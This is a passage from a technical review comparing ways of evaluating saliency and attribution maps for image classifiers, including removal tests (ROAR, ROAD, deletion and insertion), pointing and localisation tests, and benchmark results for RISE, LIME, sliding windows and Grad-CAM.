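| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
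| Most or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most or least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The order of removal changed the ranking completely when the fill was a constant colour, but with the new fill the two orders mostly agreed and retraining made little difference. Rong and colleagues therefore leave out the retraining and call their test remove and debias (ROAD). Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

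Consistency does not prove that the rankings are right, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the blurriness bias in ROAD as well. All eight methods also used gradients, whereas masking methods often mark large connected regions. If such a region were removed and filled by averaging neighbours, the outline of the smooth patch might still be visible and could reveal the object, such as a giraffe, by its shape.

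### Agreement with people

Pointing and localisation tests use unmasked pictures, so they avoid mask artefacts, but they penalise a correct map if the network relies on the background. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that reported a herd of sheep in an empty hilly landscape. A map that marks the most prominent object passes these tests even if the network relied on something else. If the network needs only an animal's head, a correct map can fail a localisation test because it does not cover the whole animal.

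Large objects also made pointing easy in a recent benchmark. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) found that a random point fell inside the object's bounding box in about 61% of its pictures. Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the box in every picture for Swin-B, a transformer that keeps a grid of features. But only 51% of the map's total importance lay within the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map.

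Arras and colleagues avoid the background problem by using computer-generated scenes of simple shapes on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about each scene, such as the colour of a particular object. The program that generates the questions also records which objects matter to the answer, and the surface contains no clues, so a correct map should mark those objects. The benchmark has 39,761 questions about single objects and 100,000 that are more complex. They used it to compare ten methods but left out those that need masked copies or a separate optimization, so the results do not show how the masking methods rank.

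### Removal tests in recent benchmarks

Klotz and colleagues compared two masking methods, a sliding window and LIME, with three methods that pass information backwards through the network. They used 1,024 test images from each of three satellite collections and two removal tests. One measures the correlation between the importance of the removed pixels and the resulting drop in score. The other measures how quickly the score falls as the most important segments disappear. Higher is better for both, and the figures are averages over the three collections:

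| Method | Correlation with drop | Speed of fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Random map | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The sliding window leads in one column but not the other, and the differences are small. As expected, it does well on the correlation, since its maps record how far the score drops when pixels are removed. On the collection with ten spectral bands, it had the slowest fall of the five methods, at 0.48 against 0.44 for random maps. Farmland or forest often covers much of a satellite image, so hiding one square leaves plenty of the same evidence.

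Klotz and colleagues also checked how reliable these measures are. They added noise to the images or to the network's weights, sometimes too little to change the predicted label and sometimes enough to change it. A reliable measure should barely react to the weak noise and react clearly to the strong noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two removal tests scored 0.56 and 0.60, and two localisation measures scored 0.52 and 0.51. On the ten-band collection, the test of how quickly the score falls received 0.61 with a black fill and 0.64 with the average value. This rose to 0.75 when the least important segments were removed first.

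Jia and colleagues used RISE as a control because it treats every kind of network the same way. On the wafer maps, RISE with 4,000 masks scored 0.09 to 0.13 on deletion across all four networks, where lower is better, while the methods suited to each network scored 0.22 to 0.54. RISE also led on insertion, scoring at least 0.82 for every network, while the other methods scored at most 0.69. For the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did no better on deletion than a random order. But RISE and the deletion test both filled masked areas with zeros, and Jia and colleagues repeated the test with blur for the other methods but not for RISE. Testing RISE with blur would show how much of its lead depends on the shared fill.

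The results were very different on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects and materials, some of them defective. The networks had to tell defective items from good ones. Jia and colleagues tested 200 defective items and also measured how well each map overlapped the marked defect:

| Network | Deletion, suited method | Deletion, RISE | Overlap, suited method | Overlap, RISE | Insertion, suited method | Insertion, RISE |
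|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.165 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 | 0.206 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 | 0.116 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

Deletion and overlap rank Grad-CAM and RISE in opposite order for all four networks. For the first three, Grad-CAM scores better on deletion, but RISE's maps match the defects better. The reverse is true for ViT-Tiny. Insertion gives the same ranking as overlap for three of the four networks.

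Jia and colleagues suggest that RISE did badly on deletion because these networks had learned different features from earlier training on ImageNet. Another possible explanation is a mask artifact, since the networks may classify blank patches as defects. With RISE's ranking, DenseNet121's probability for its original answer averaged 0.94 over the whole removal, so it stayed high even with most of the picture gone. If blank patches do register as defects, nearly all of RISE's masked pictures would get high "defective" scores, and the map would be mostly noise. Running the networks on blanked-out pictures of good items would test this.

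A finer grid did not help. ViT-Tiny's deletion score, where lower is better, rose from 0.656 with 8 cells per side to 0.989 with 16. But finer grids need more masks, and Jia and colleagues did not test whether adding them would improve the score.

Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One of their removal tests measures the correlation between the importance of hidden pixels and the change in score, using 20 sets of 224 pixels per picture. The average correlations all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). Each set covers less than half a percent of the picture, so hiding it probably changes the score too little to measure. In a second removal test, which hides pixels 448 at a time, RISE had the highest score on three of the eight networks, but the differences between methods were not significant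 after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

### Location, stability and time

Masking methods have a clearer advantage on networks whose internal features do not suit Grad-CAM. The table gives pointing accuracy from Nishankar and colleagues. ViT-B/16 is a plain vision transformer, and the two versions of EfficientViT use a cheaper form of attention:

| Pointing accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
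|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 95 | 76 | 78 | 96 | 88 |
| RISE | 82 | 73 | 68 | 92 | 78 |
| LIME | 94 | 87 | 86 | 80 | 90 |
| Grad-CAM | 98 | 93 | 100 | 70 | 55 |

Grad-CAM leads on the first three networks but falls to 55% on EfficientViT-B2, below the 61% for a random point. The masking methods do much better there because they use only the network's inputs and outputs. SmoothGrad, a gradient method, scores 92% there, at least as well as all three masking methods. A ranking of methods on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another, with an average correlation of only 0.35 between networks.

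The masking methods differ most in stability, meaning how little a map changes when the picture changes slightly. RISE had the best average rank for stability of the 11 methods that work on all eight networks, while LIME was among the worst. But RISE's maps were also nearly flat, as we would expect from the large constant it adds to every pixel, and a flat map has little room to change. Klotz and colleagues found a similar weakness in one of their stability measures, on which random maps beat every real method in two of the three satellite collections.

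Masking methods were slower than Grad-CAM in both benchmarks. On satellite images, Klotz and colleagues needed 0.12 seconds for a Grad-CAM map, 2.0 seconds for a sliding-window map and 28.6 seconds for a LIME map. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds, RISE 0.67, LIME 1.5 and the sliding window 11. Other researchers needed 8 to 26 seconds to make a RISE map for ResNet50 with 8,000 masks, so Nishankar and colleagues probably used far fewer masks, which may have lowered the quality of their RISE maps.

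Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the computationally intensive masking methods bring little practical gain. They base this largely on the pointing game with boxes, which they consider too easy. They prefer to measure how much of a map lies within the object's exact outline, but they computed this only for gradient methods, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++.
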